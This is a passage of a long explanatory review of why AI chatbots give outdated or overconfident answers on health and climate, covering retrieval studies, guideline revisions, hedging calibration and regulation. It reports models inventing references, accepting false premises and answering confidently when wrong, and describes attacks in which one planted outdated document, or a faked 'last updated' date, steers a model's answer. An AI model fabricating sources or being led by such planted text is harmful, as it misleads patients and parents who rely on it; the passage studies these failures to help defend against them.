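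Language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39%, the search found nothing useful, and in 33% it found a different source with different details. For instance, a BBC Hindi article says Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English pages say 10–12%. Answers based on a different source count as errors if they disagree with the BBC, even if another reputable source supports them. Misreading the right source caused only 3% of errors.

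False assumptions in a question reduced accuracy far more. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in some questions, for example by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. The accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A parent who writes "since the CDC recommends hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn" may be making a similar mistake in good faith, although the experiment used invented assumptions rather than outdated ones.

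Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, collected questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 answered 49% of them correctly without search and 70% with it. For each failure by the two best systems, the researchers ran the model again with only the documents that contain the answer and, if it succeeded, added the other search results back. In the most common pattern, the model succeeded with the right documents alone and failed once conflicting ones were added.

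The two studies' results probably differ because their questions do. A story published this morning has few conflicting versions online, so the difficulty is finding it. Years of conflicting figures for the carbon budget are online, so the conflict that Hu and colleagues describe is more likely to be the problem for climate and health. Experts revised the hardest questions in that study until leading models failed, so its results may overstate how often models fail after a successful search. On guideline questions, where old versions also stay online, Guan and colleagues found that search changed accuracy on current advice by only a few points in either direction.

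### One outdated document

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how easily an old document displaces a right answer. They collected 317 real reversals of official advice or rules, with 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They first asked each question without any document and kept the set E that the model answered correctly. Then they added one short statement of the old advice, with its year, and calculated the share of those answers that became wrong:

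$$P = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i^*]$$

Here ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the model's new answer and y<sub>i</sub>* is the current one. Two small models gave these results on the medical questions:

| What accompanied the old advice | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Its year only | 37% | 30% |
| The label "most current" | 61% | 34% |
| An instruction to follow it | 75% | 66% |
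| Both the label and the instruction | 76% | 66% |

The instruction told models to prefer the document if it conflicted with their existing knowledge, so the higher rates partly measure how closely models follow instructions. A developer who wants answers based on documents might well give this instruction, but the rates of 30% and 37% are better evidence of poor judgment.

Larger models were no less likely to lose right answers. With the instruction, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its right medical answers and Qwen2.5 72B lost 85%. Losses were smallest in software, at 17% to 35%. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law and 2 of 18 in software. Ahmed and colleagues do not state whether GPT-5.5's prompt included the instruction, so its 89% loss in medicine may not be comparable with the lower rates in the table.

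Six open-weight models corrected between 97% and 100% of their earlier mistakes when the document gave the current advice instead. They readily followed documents whether or not the advice was still current. In DriftMedQA, retrieval similarly made two small models more willing to approve outdated advice. *HoH* (2025), an earlier test with 96,124 questions, also found that outdated documents make models prone to confident wrong answers.

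### Dates and explicit ends of validity

Ahmed and colleagues next tested whether models can tell when a document has expired. For 50 reversals, they showed the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, which fell once before the advice ended and once after. They then subtracted the share of old answers after the end from the share before it. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that ignored the date would score 0:

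| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the models were given a publication date, which is a poor substitute for the date the advice ended. A model can't tell from a 2018 document and a 2024 question that the advice changed in 2021, so it has to remember the change. When the end date was stated, the models only had to compare two dates, which the large ones did almost perfectly. Further experiments on the large models' activations support this explanation, because the components that handled the end of validity also handled ordinary comparisons of numbers.

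A warning may not be enough for small models. In a separate prompt, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it gave wrong answers to 35 of 53 questions it had answered correctly on its own.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep old documents away from the model. Their program took the four passages closest in meaning to the question and ranked them again by

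$$s = 0.5\cos(q,d) + 0.5\,r(d) + 0.1\,I(d)$$

where r runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest, and I is 1 if the text explicitly mentions a replacement. An old page with a similarity of 0.90 would score 0.45, and the newest page with a similarity of 0.80 would score 0.90. In tests with Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o, this lowered the share of right answers lost by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The best result was a fall from 62% to 53%, so more than half were still lost. When the dates in the collection were wrong, the program never chose the current document.

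### Applying a revised guideline

Even with the right text in the prompt, a model can apply it badly. Zeng and colleagues tested this with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 revised recommendations from 308 pairs of older and newer guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and the supporting passage from the new guideline, and asked for the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer reflected the change, whether it was clinically correct and whether it included every important part of the revision. The results for five of the models were:

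| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which is 20 points for the best model. The definitions partly explain this gap, because an answer that applies a change in full almost always reflects it too. An answer can also leave out a detail and still be safe to follow. The middle column matters more to a patient, and in that column GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong about one time in twelve when given the new guidance.

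Two surgeons checked 300 answers, with extra cases of some kinds of revision. They found that 144 did not fully apply the change, and 61 of those were clinically incorrect. Their check matters because GPT-5 had also extracted and verified the revisions, so its errors could have affected both the questions and the grades.

Qwen3-4B's answers retained outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, 10.6% where it had widened the group of patients, and 3.0% where it had added something new. The last figure is naturally low because a new recommendation has little old content to retain. The 10.7% represents only about 16 answers from one small model, and Zeng and colleagues do not break down the results this way for the GPT-5.6 models.

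A model can cite current guidance but express an outdated level of confidence. Suppose a 2019 guideline says that doctors should prescribe a drug, and the 2025 version says that they may consider it because later trials were less convincing. A model that cites the 2025 version but writes "should" overstates the current evidence for the drug. Checking only that the model named the right drug will miss this error, and the model may have good reason to be confident in the rest of its answer.

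Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. The instruction had no detectable effect on how often the model applied a change in full.

### Citations that don't support the answer

CLINB, Huebscher and colleagues' test of climate questions, shows how models cite sources when they cannot search. The questions came from the logs of a public climate chatbot. Forty academics and 17 volunteers from a climate education group prepared and compared answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro turned their 8,654 judgments into draft grading guides. Six senior researchers, five of them climate scientists with leading roles in IPCC or US assessments, corrected the guides.

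The models synthesized the science well but were much worse at citing sources for it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 ranked above the best answers that people had prepared with help from a weaker model. The prompt required a web address for every piece of evidence, but OpenAI's o3 invented about a quarter of its references. When the prompt required pictures, 50% to 80% of the image links were invented. The automatic check tested only whether an address existed, so the share of references that failed to support the text could be higher. As a side effect of the grading guides, the automatic grader often gave high marks to correct statements without a source.

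Retrieval largely prevents invented web addresses, because a system can restrict its citations to pages that the search returned. But a real page can still contradict the answer that cites it. When Walters and colleagues tested models with saved search results, this happened in 1% of Luna's answers and 9% of those from Qwen3-8B, the weakest model.

These contradictions occurred mostly in outdated answers. When models had to name a source for an open question, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A program that compared each claim with its cited page would have caught most of the outdated answers, because the models had cited pages that someone had since updated, such as a footballer's Wikipedia article. It would not have caught the PayPal error, where the model cited an old article that supported the claim.

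### Validity periods, version links and claim checks

The results with explicit end dates suggest storing a validity period with each statement. An entry for the carbon budget published in 2025 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | 130 GtCO₂ from the start of 2025, for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5 °C |
| Source | *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* |
| Valid from | June 2025 |
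| Valid until | June 2026 |
| Replaced by | *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* |

The figure is 130 in both editions, but the starting date differs, and the entry keeps a model from combining the two. Nobody could have filled in the last two fields in June 2025, so the method depends as much on someone updating the old entry when the new edition appears as it does on software.

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, show how a search program can use such periods. If a rule is valid from s to e and the question concerns time t, the distance between them is

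$$\Delta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le t \le e \\ \min(|t-s|,\,|t-e|) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program ranks search results by differences in date and similarity in meaning, and gives time more weight when the question mentions a date. It assigns a time period to each clause because an amendment usually leaves most of a document unchanged. The method improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6% on questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. However, a language model wrote both the questions and the documents, with clearly stated dates, which real guidelines often lack. Ranking also can't help if the first search misses the valid document.

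Links between versions let a system move from an old document to its successor. *VersionRAG* (2025) stores versions and their changes in a network and answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with 58% for plain retrieval. Guidelines from bodies that disagree, such as the AAP's and CDC's vaccine schedules in the United States, need a link that marks the conflict, because neither replaces the other. *ARCagent* (2026) keeps both coexisting and superseded guidelines in its collection and flags conflicts between them instead of returning the single best match.

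*SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these measures for 57 guidelines on breast and prostate cancer. The system marks guidelines that contain an update notice and checks every claim in an answer against the retrieved passages. It then opens each cited page to confirm that the claim is there. It also checks for outdated advice, but may flag advice as outdated only if it can quote the newer passage. This keeps the model from relying on its memory of old guidelines.

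One group of test questions named an outdated treatment standard alongside the current one. The share of fully correct answers to these questions was:

| System | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 56.5% | 21.3% | 10.2% |
| Retrieval by keyword | 50.9% | 62.0% | 42.6% |
| Retrieval by embedding | 43.5% | 53.7% | 38.0% |
| SentryLine | 59.3% | 50.9% | 44.4% |

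Retrieval greatly helped the two models with little knowledge of these guidelines, but ordinary retrieval made Gemini worse than no retrieval at all. With SentryLine, Gemini scored about three points higher than it did without retrieval. With DeepSeek, SentryLine did worse than a simple keyword search. Kumar and colleagues report much larger gains on questions that require several steps of clinical reasoning, but these questions test the handling of outdated advice less directly. The experiments with explicit end dates are therefore stronger evidence for version checks than the performance of the complete SentryLine system.

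### When the newer document is the wrong one

A simpler design would always prefer the latest document, and models already tend to favour newer ones. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages per query. They then added invented dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the models rank the passages again. The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. Neighbouring passages were dated a year apart, so the average shift was only a few places, but individual passages moved by as many as 95. A website could exploit this by changing the "last updated" line on an old page.

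Newer pages may also be about a different question. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can mistake a recent page about the United States for an update to a worldwide figure. In two earlier tests of outdated evidence, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the right one, so a model could succeed just by choosing the newest, which makes the task look easier than it is.

Some old rules still apply to some people. Nam and colleagues give the example of students who enrolled before 2021 and still follow the old graduation requirements. Medicine has similar cases, such as a patient whose treatment began under an earlier protocol. Recent evidence can also be weaker than the evidence it appears to replace. In 2020, *The Lancet* retracted what was then the newest large study of hydroxychloroquine, 13 days after publishing it.

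Using the later of two documents is reasonable when both are versions of the same body's guideline and the question is about the present. When different bodies disagree, as the AAP and the CDC do on hepatitis B vaccine at birth, the dates are not a basis for choosing which advice to follow, and the answer has to include both positions and attribute each to the body that holds it.

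## Wording answers that may be out of date or disputed

An answer that gives both the AAP's and the CDC's positions on hepatitis B vaccination at birth can still mislead a parent if it doesn't say when each body took its position. The word "probably" can also mislead if the parent can't tell whether it means that experts are unsure about the vaccine or that the model's recall may be unreliable.

### The parts of a dated answer

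An answer that may go out of date needs up to six parts. For the question of which infectious disease kills the most people, they could be:

| Part | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Tuberculosis is the deadliest infectious disease | The reader has no answer |
| Date | In 2025 | An answer from 2022 looks current |
| Source | WHO's *10 facts on tuberculosis* | The reader can't check the claim |
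| Scientific confidence | WHO states the ranking without qualification | Weak evidence looks like strong evidence |
| Model confidence | "From a page opened today" or "from memory" | A guess looks like a fact that the model looked up |
| Where to check | WHO's next yearly tuberculosis report | The reader won't notice when the answer changes |

An answer should give the date of its data, and add the publication date if the two differ much. A percentage expressing the model's own doubt is less useful than it seems, because confidence scores barely distinguish facts that have changed from facts that haven't. Saying whether and when the model looked the answer up gives readers a better idea of whether it could be out of date.

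A link alone is an unreliable way to identify a source. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* reports that all the links four chatbots gave led to real pages from reputable organisations, but some, particularly those to the CDC, later stopped working. A reader who also has the document's title and date can still look for it elsewhere.

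Many answers need only the claim. For example, flu has peaked in winter in temperate countries for generations, and adding five more parts to that statement would only make it harder to read.

### Two answers rewritten

A poor answer about the remaining carbon budget might read:

> According to the IPCC, the world can probably emit about 500 billion more tonnes of CO₂ before warming passes 1.5 °C. Climate estimates are uncertain and may change, so it's worth checking the latest science.

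In December 2026, a better one would be:

> From the start of 2026, the world could emit about 130 billion tonnes of CO₂ and still have a 50% chance of keeping warming within 1.5 °C, or 80 billion for a 67% chance. Both estimates come from *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, a yearly update of the IPCC's main figures, published in June 2026. They are rough, and could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on how much other emissions are cut. You may also see 500 billion, the IPCC's 2021 figure, which counts from the start of 2020. A search on 5 December 2026 found no newer estimate, and the next edition is due in June 2027.

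The most important change is the number, but replacing 500 with 130 would not by itself fix the other faults. "Probably" could have meant either that the budget gives an even chance of success or that the model was unsure of the figure. The new answer includes the 50% chance in the definition of the budget and shows the model's doubt by giving the date of its search.

With the starting date, readers know to subtract the emissions of 2026, about 42 billion tonnes at the recent rate, and to do so only once. The warning that estimates "may change" was true but useless, since it would fit any answer about the climate. The new wording gives the size of the uncertainty and the month of the next update. The old IPCC figure stays in because readers will see it on other pages and might otherwise mistake it for a correction.

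On vaccines, a poor answer might be:

> The CDC recommends hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns. Vaccine guidance can change, so talk to your doctor.

A better one would be:

> US authorities disagree on whether every newborn should get a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society for children's doctors, recommends it. In December 2025, the CDC's advisory committee voted to leave the decision to parents and doctors if the mother has tested negative for hepatitis B. A federal judge later paused the government's changes to the vaccine schedule, and the government appealed in May 2026. Officials said a shorter schedule would match those of other wealthy countries and help restore trust. The AAP replied that no new evidence about safety or effectiveness justified the change. A search on 5 December 2026 did not show which federal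 recommendation is in force. The first dose is due soon after birth, so it would be best to ask your doctor before then.

The first answer presents one body's former position as the only one. The second gives dates for the committee's vote and the government's appeal, so a parent who finds a CDC page from before December 2025 can see that it predates the dispute. It expresses doubt only about the current federal position, which the search did not settle, and not about the vaccine. If the search had settled that point, the answer should omit the sentence expressing doubt. The second answer keeps the advice to talk to a doctor and adds a reason to do it early.

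Neither rewritten answer is short, so a chatbot could put the first sentence or two at the top and the rest below, as long as the part everyone reads includes the date and mentions any dispute.

### Whether models' words match probabilities

Both rewrites use numbers and dates where the poor answers used vague words. Models can translate a probability into a suitable word, but they are less reliable at expressing their own confidence in words.

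Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models lists of 100 simulated predictions, such as the chance of a catastrophic flood next year. Each model had to describe how likely the event was using one of seven terms from the IPCC's scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and how certain the prediction was using one of seven phrases, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

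The main score checks whether a model uses stronger words for higher numbers. It compares every pair of cases that received different words:

$$\text{order score} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose a model calls chances of 25% and 65% "unlikely" and chances of 45% and 85% "likely". If each "unlikely" chance is paired with each "likely" one, the "likely" chance is higher in three of the four pairs, which gives a score of 0.75. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then lower the score if the model never uses some of the available words. They call the result calibration, although it doesn't measure how often the predictions come true.

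OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a predecessor of the GPT-6 series, scored 0.96 on likelihood words. Its choices were also close to expert usage, differing by an average of 0.08 from the middle of each word's accepted range, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for most of the other models. It always gave the same words for the same list. But it scored only 0.37 on certainty phrases, and no model exceeded 0.40. All nine models used a narrow range of moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". Giving the models the exact likelihood and concentration of the predictions did not help.

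The low scores for certainty are partly a product of the test. Even in the most scattered lists, the predictions had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have described none of them well, yet models lost points for avoiding it. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the variance of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. That is still far below its score for likelihood, and the tightest lists warranted firmer words than "somewhat certain".

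A model's hedges could be informative even if it used them in its own way, as long as "perhaps" always went with one level of confidence and "probably" with another. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by checking how many of the model's other sampled answers contradicted it, then averaged the estimates for each hedge and, separately, for unhedged sentences.

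If hedges carried distinct meanings, these averages would be far apart. Liu and Cohan measure the distance with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They also used each hedge's average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences, first on the same task and then on a different one:

| Model | Spread between hedges | Error on the same task | Error on a different task |
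|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

If GPT-5's hedges had an average confidence of 0.75, a spread of 0.16 would put most of them within about 0.12 of that average. The error for GPT-5 also more than doubled on a new task, so a reader who had learned what its "likely" meant in trivia answers could not assume it meant the same in medical ones.

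Models ranked their hedges much less consistently across tasks when unhedged sentences were excluded. The rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can therefore infer something about these models' confidence from whether a sentence is hedged, but little from whether the hedge is "perhaps" or "probably". A prompt meant to make models more aware of their own uncertainty brought the hedges even closer together.

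These results are based on measuring confidence by repeated sampling, which misses an outdated answer if the model gives it every time. Developers would do better to set the wording outside the model, by using a published scale to convert a tested probability into a word and by copying the IPCC's or WHO's certainty terms unchanged.

### How summaries lose qualifications

Many models do not copy the terms unchanged when they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts (200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles). They began with four older models in early 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025.

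They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can drop the limits on whom a finding covers, change the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation. One abstract reported that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. The summary from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

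Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The shares in the summaries were:

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

None of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

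The percentages overstate the harm, because some of the changes make little difference. One summary changed a finding that coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats to say that it "does not significantly increase" them, which would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims. They also tried only one wording of the request for accuracy, and another might work better.

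Changing a finding from the past tense to the present matters when the finding can go out of date. A flu vaccine that reduced hospital admissions by 40% last winter may do better or worse this winter, because both the virus and the vaccine change. Writing "the vaccine reduces admissions by 40%" removes the only sign that the figure belongs to a particular season. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. This would be an easy way to keep some indication that the results are from an earlier time, although they did not test it.

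A model that can't get past a journal's paywall may read only the abstract, which can leave out qualifications made in the full paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, but the study tested only one model on a few journals from a single publisher. Abstracts may also be becoming less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found 23% fewer words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, though nobody has shown the same for medicine or climate science.

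### Caveats and refusals in medical answers

In February 2025, researchers put 250 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes the audit, which appeared in *BMJ Open* in 2026. Experts called an answer problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

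By that standard, 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots still answered with consistent confidence and few caveats. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

The chatbots rarely refused to answer, and they sounded just as sure when they were wrong. Most of these questions had a good answer, so the low number of refusals would not have been a fault if the answers had been right. About 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, so a chatbot had to keep producing items after it had run out of correct ones. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer.

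The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The models they tested are also nearly two years old. In a smaller test of newer models, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* found an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury. Four of those answers came from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, with none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. None of the 44 answers was potentially harmful.

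Newer models still invent sources. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that, on questions about the skin disease rosacea, 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were 10% to 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific reference for 70% of the questions, which leaves readers with less to check but spares them a search for papers that don't exist.

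### How readers respond to hedges

A model's well-calibrated confidence doesn't help readers if they come away with a different impression of how reliable its answers are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) distinguishes two gaps between the model's internal confidence and readers' confidence in its answers. The calibration gap is the difference in how well each matches the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, if the model's internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 and readers' confidence in the same answers had an AUROC of 0.60, the discrimination gap would be 0.15.

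In the experiments, people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, though the answers were no more accurate. Explanations worded to match the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps. This is good evidence that wording matters, but matching the wording to the model's confidence can't correct an error when the model is confidently wrong. If a model is 95% confident in an outdated answer, reporting that confidence accurately will make readers more sure of the answer.

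The form of the warning also affects what people do. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing a model's uncertainty to people using it to make decisions. Marking individual words made people agree with the model more, without making them better at spotting its errors. A rating for the whole answer lowered their confidence in their final decision. Marking the relations between parts of the answer made people click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead.

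That last result suggests that a hedge may not send readers to a newer source. According to the controlled studies that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews, access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when they support the answer only weakly. A sentence such as "The next edition is due in June 2027" at least tells readers when to look for newer information, which a confidence rating doesn't.

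A warning on every answer can't help readers decide what to check, though a developer might still prefer it because it is easy to add and covers every change that the model misses. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, and a classifier flagged 300 questions as changeable. With a warning on every answer, a reader would have to check all 1,000 to find the 100 errors. With warnings on only the flagged answers, a reader would check 300 and find 65 errors, which is more than one in five instead of one in ten. The other 35 errors would carry no warning.

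Blanket hedging also creates false doubt. The IPCC calls human influence on warming unequivocal, so "many scientists believe that humans are probably warming the planet" misreports the science. Adding "guidance can change" to a statement that the measles vaccine does not cause autism suggests that the finding is provisional. Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases in 2026 by early October, and a parent there who delays vaccination because of such a sentence puts their child at real risk of measles.

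A model should qualify only the specific claims it is unsure of. For example, it can state without qualification that humans are warming the planet, then give a wide range for the remaining carbon budget. If its confidence in one detail falls below the threshold for answering, it can leave that detail out and still answer the rest of the question.

### When authorities disagree

When health authorities disagree, a chatbot can follow one of them, report each position with its evidence, or judge the evidence itself.

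Following one body is the simplest approach and gives predictable answers. Readers know whose advice they are getting and who is responsible for it. It is also the right approach for questions about that body's own rules, such as what the federal schedule says or what an insurer that follows it must cover. And the model doesn't have to make a scientific judgment that it may get wrong.

The US government took this approach with America.gov, a chatbot it launched on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News, and reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cite agencies that Health Secretary Kennedy runs, including the CDC. A chatbot limited to those sources cannot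 present the AAP's advice on hepatitis B vaccination at birth as an equal alternative, however good its search or calibration.

A single body can also change its position for reasons other than evidence, and a chatbot's operator can change what the chatbot will discuss. The Straits Times reported in *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) that America.gov at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions within about two days. During the change, some users got answers about the election while others got refusals, according to Lotz (2026) in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. These were not health questions, and it isn't clear who or what caused the change. But a parent using such a service would have no way to tell whether an answer had changed because of new evidence or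 because the chatbot had been given a new instruction.

Brown (2026) reported in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many pediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC. Choosing the AAP instead would suit those pediatricians, but it would still hide the federal position from parents who need to know it.

A strong argument for judging the evidence directly is that authorities are sometimes wrong. A chatbot that followed WHO in March 2020 would have told people that COVID-19 was not airborne. Kennedy made a broader case on the day America.gov opened, when he said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" and criticised officials who tell Americans to defer to experts. The government's own chatbot takes the opposite approach and uses only official sources.

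The evidence on models' judgment doesn't support Kennedy's confidence. When Lu gave models the evidence behind IPCC conclusions, already selected and summarised by experts, the best model matched the IPCC's certainty level only 66% of the time. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may find broad scientific claims more credible than people do, and warns that they may not correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Those tests used older models, and newer ones may judge better. But a parent still can't easily check how a chatbot weighed the trials, whereas the AAP publishes its reasons under its own name.

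Reporting each position also has a risk, because two positions side by side can look equally strong. The *BMJ Open* audit counted false balance between scientific and unscientific claims as a fault. A model can avoid this by giving each side's reasons as well as its conclusion. The rewritten answer on hepatitis B does this. Readers can see that the officials' reasons include no new finding against the vaccine, and the model doesn't have to grade any trials.

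Reporting each position is the best default for disputed advice, but it is wrong for factual questions on which independent bodies have long agreed. Answers to those questions should state the finding and its support.

In October 2026, staff at a behavioral economics center at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT about the measles vaccine. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination and gave the CDC's schedule of two doses, at 12–15 months and 4–6 years. It said that two doses are 97% effective and that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. When asked what a parent could tell a doctor to support a decision not to vaccinate, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help prepare questions.

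The test was informal, and its questions avoided the hardest problem, because the AAP and the CDC have no comparable dispute over whether children should get the measles vaccine. When asked for key papers on the vaccine's risks, ChatGPT promised to separate papers on real adverse effects from those that later research had contradicted or journals had retracted, but it listed none. A parent who already suspects a cover-up may take the missing list as confirmation. A better answer would have named the known rare harms, such as seizures brought on by fever, and explained that *The Lancet* retracted the 1998 paper that started the autism scare.

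## Reliability standards for health and climate answers

A chatbot's intended use mostly determines whether any rule requires it to give a parent the current vaccine schedule. The strictest rules apply to medical products and mostly don't apply to general-purpose chatbots. Separate rules cover researchers who test chatbots and scientists who use AI to write assessments.

### Laws and official guidance

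In January 2024 WHO published guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in images and sound as well as text. It contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and health services. WHO asks developers to design models to perform well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy and reliability. It warns that models can produce false or incomplete statements and that health workers may trust them too much. It also asks governments to require independent audits once a model is in wide use. The guidance is not binding and gives no figure for acceptable accuracy, so a developer could claim to follow it with almost any error rate.

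In the United States, a 2016 law decides which medical software counts as a device, and the FDA publishes non-binding guidance on how it reads that law. Its current guidance on clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals choose tests and treatments, dates from January 2026. Such software escapes regulation as a device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals
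- it works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline
- it gives its recommendations to health professionals
- it lets those professionals review the basis of each recommendation for themselves

The last condition offers some protection against outdated advice, because a doctor who can see that a recommendation comes from a 2019 guideline can look for a newer one. But the condition only requires that the basis for a recommendation be open to review, even if it is out of date. Software that advises patients can't use this exemption. Whether it counts as a device depends on its intended use, and a general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to count as one if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment.

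The EU's AI Act is binding, but its accuracy rule has not yet taken effect. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include many medical devices and software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

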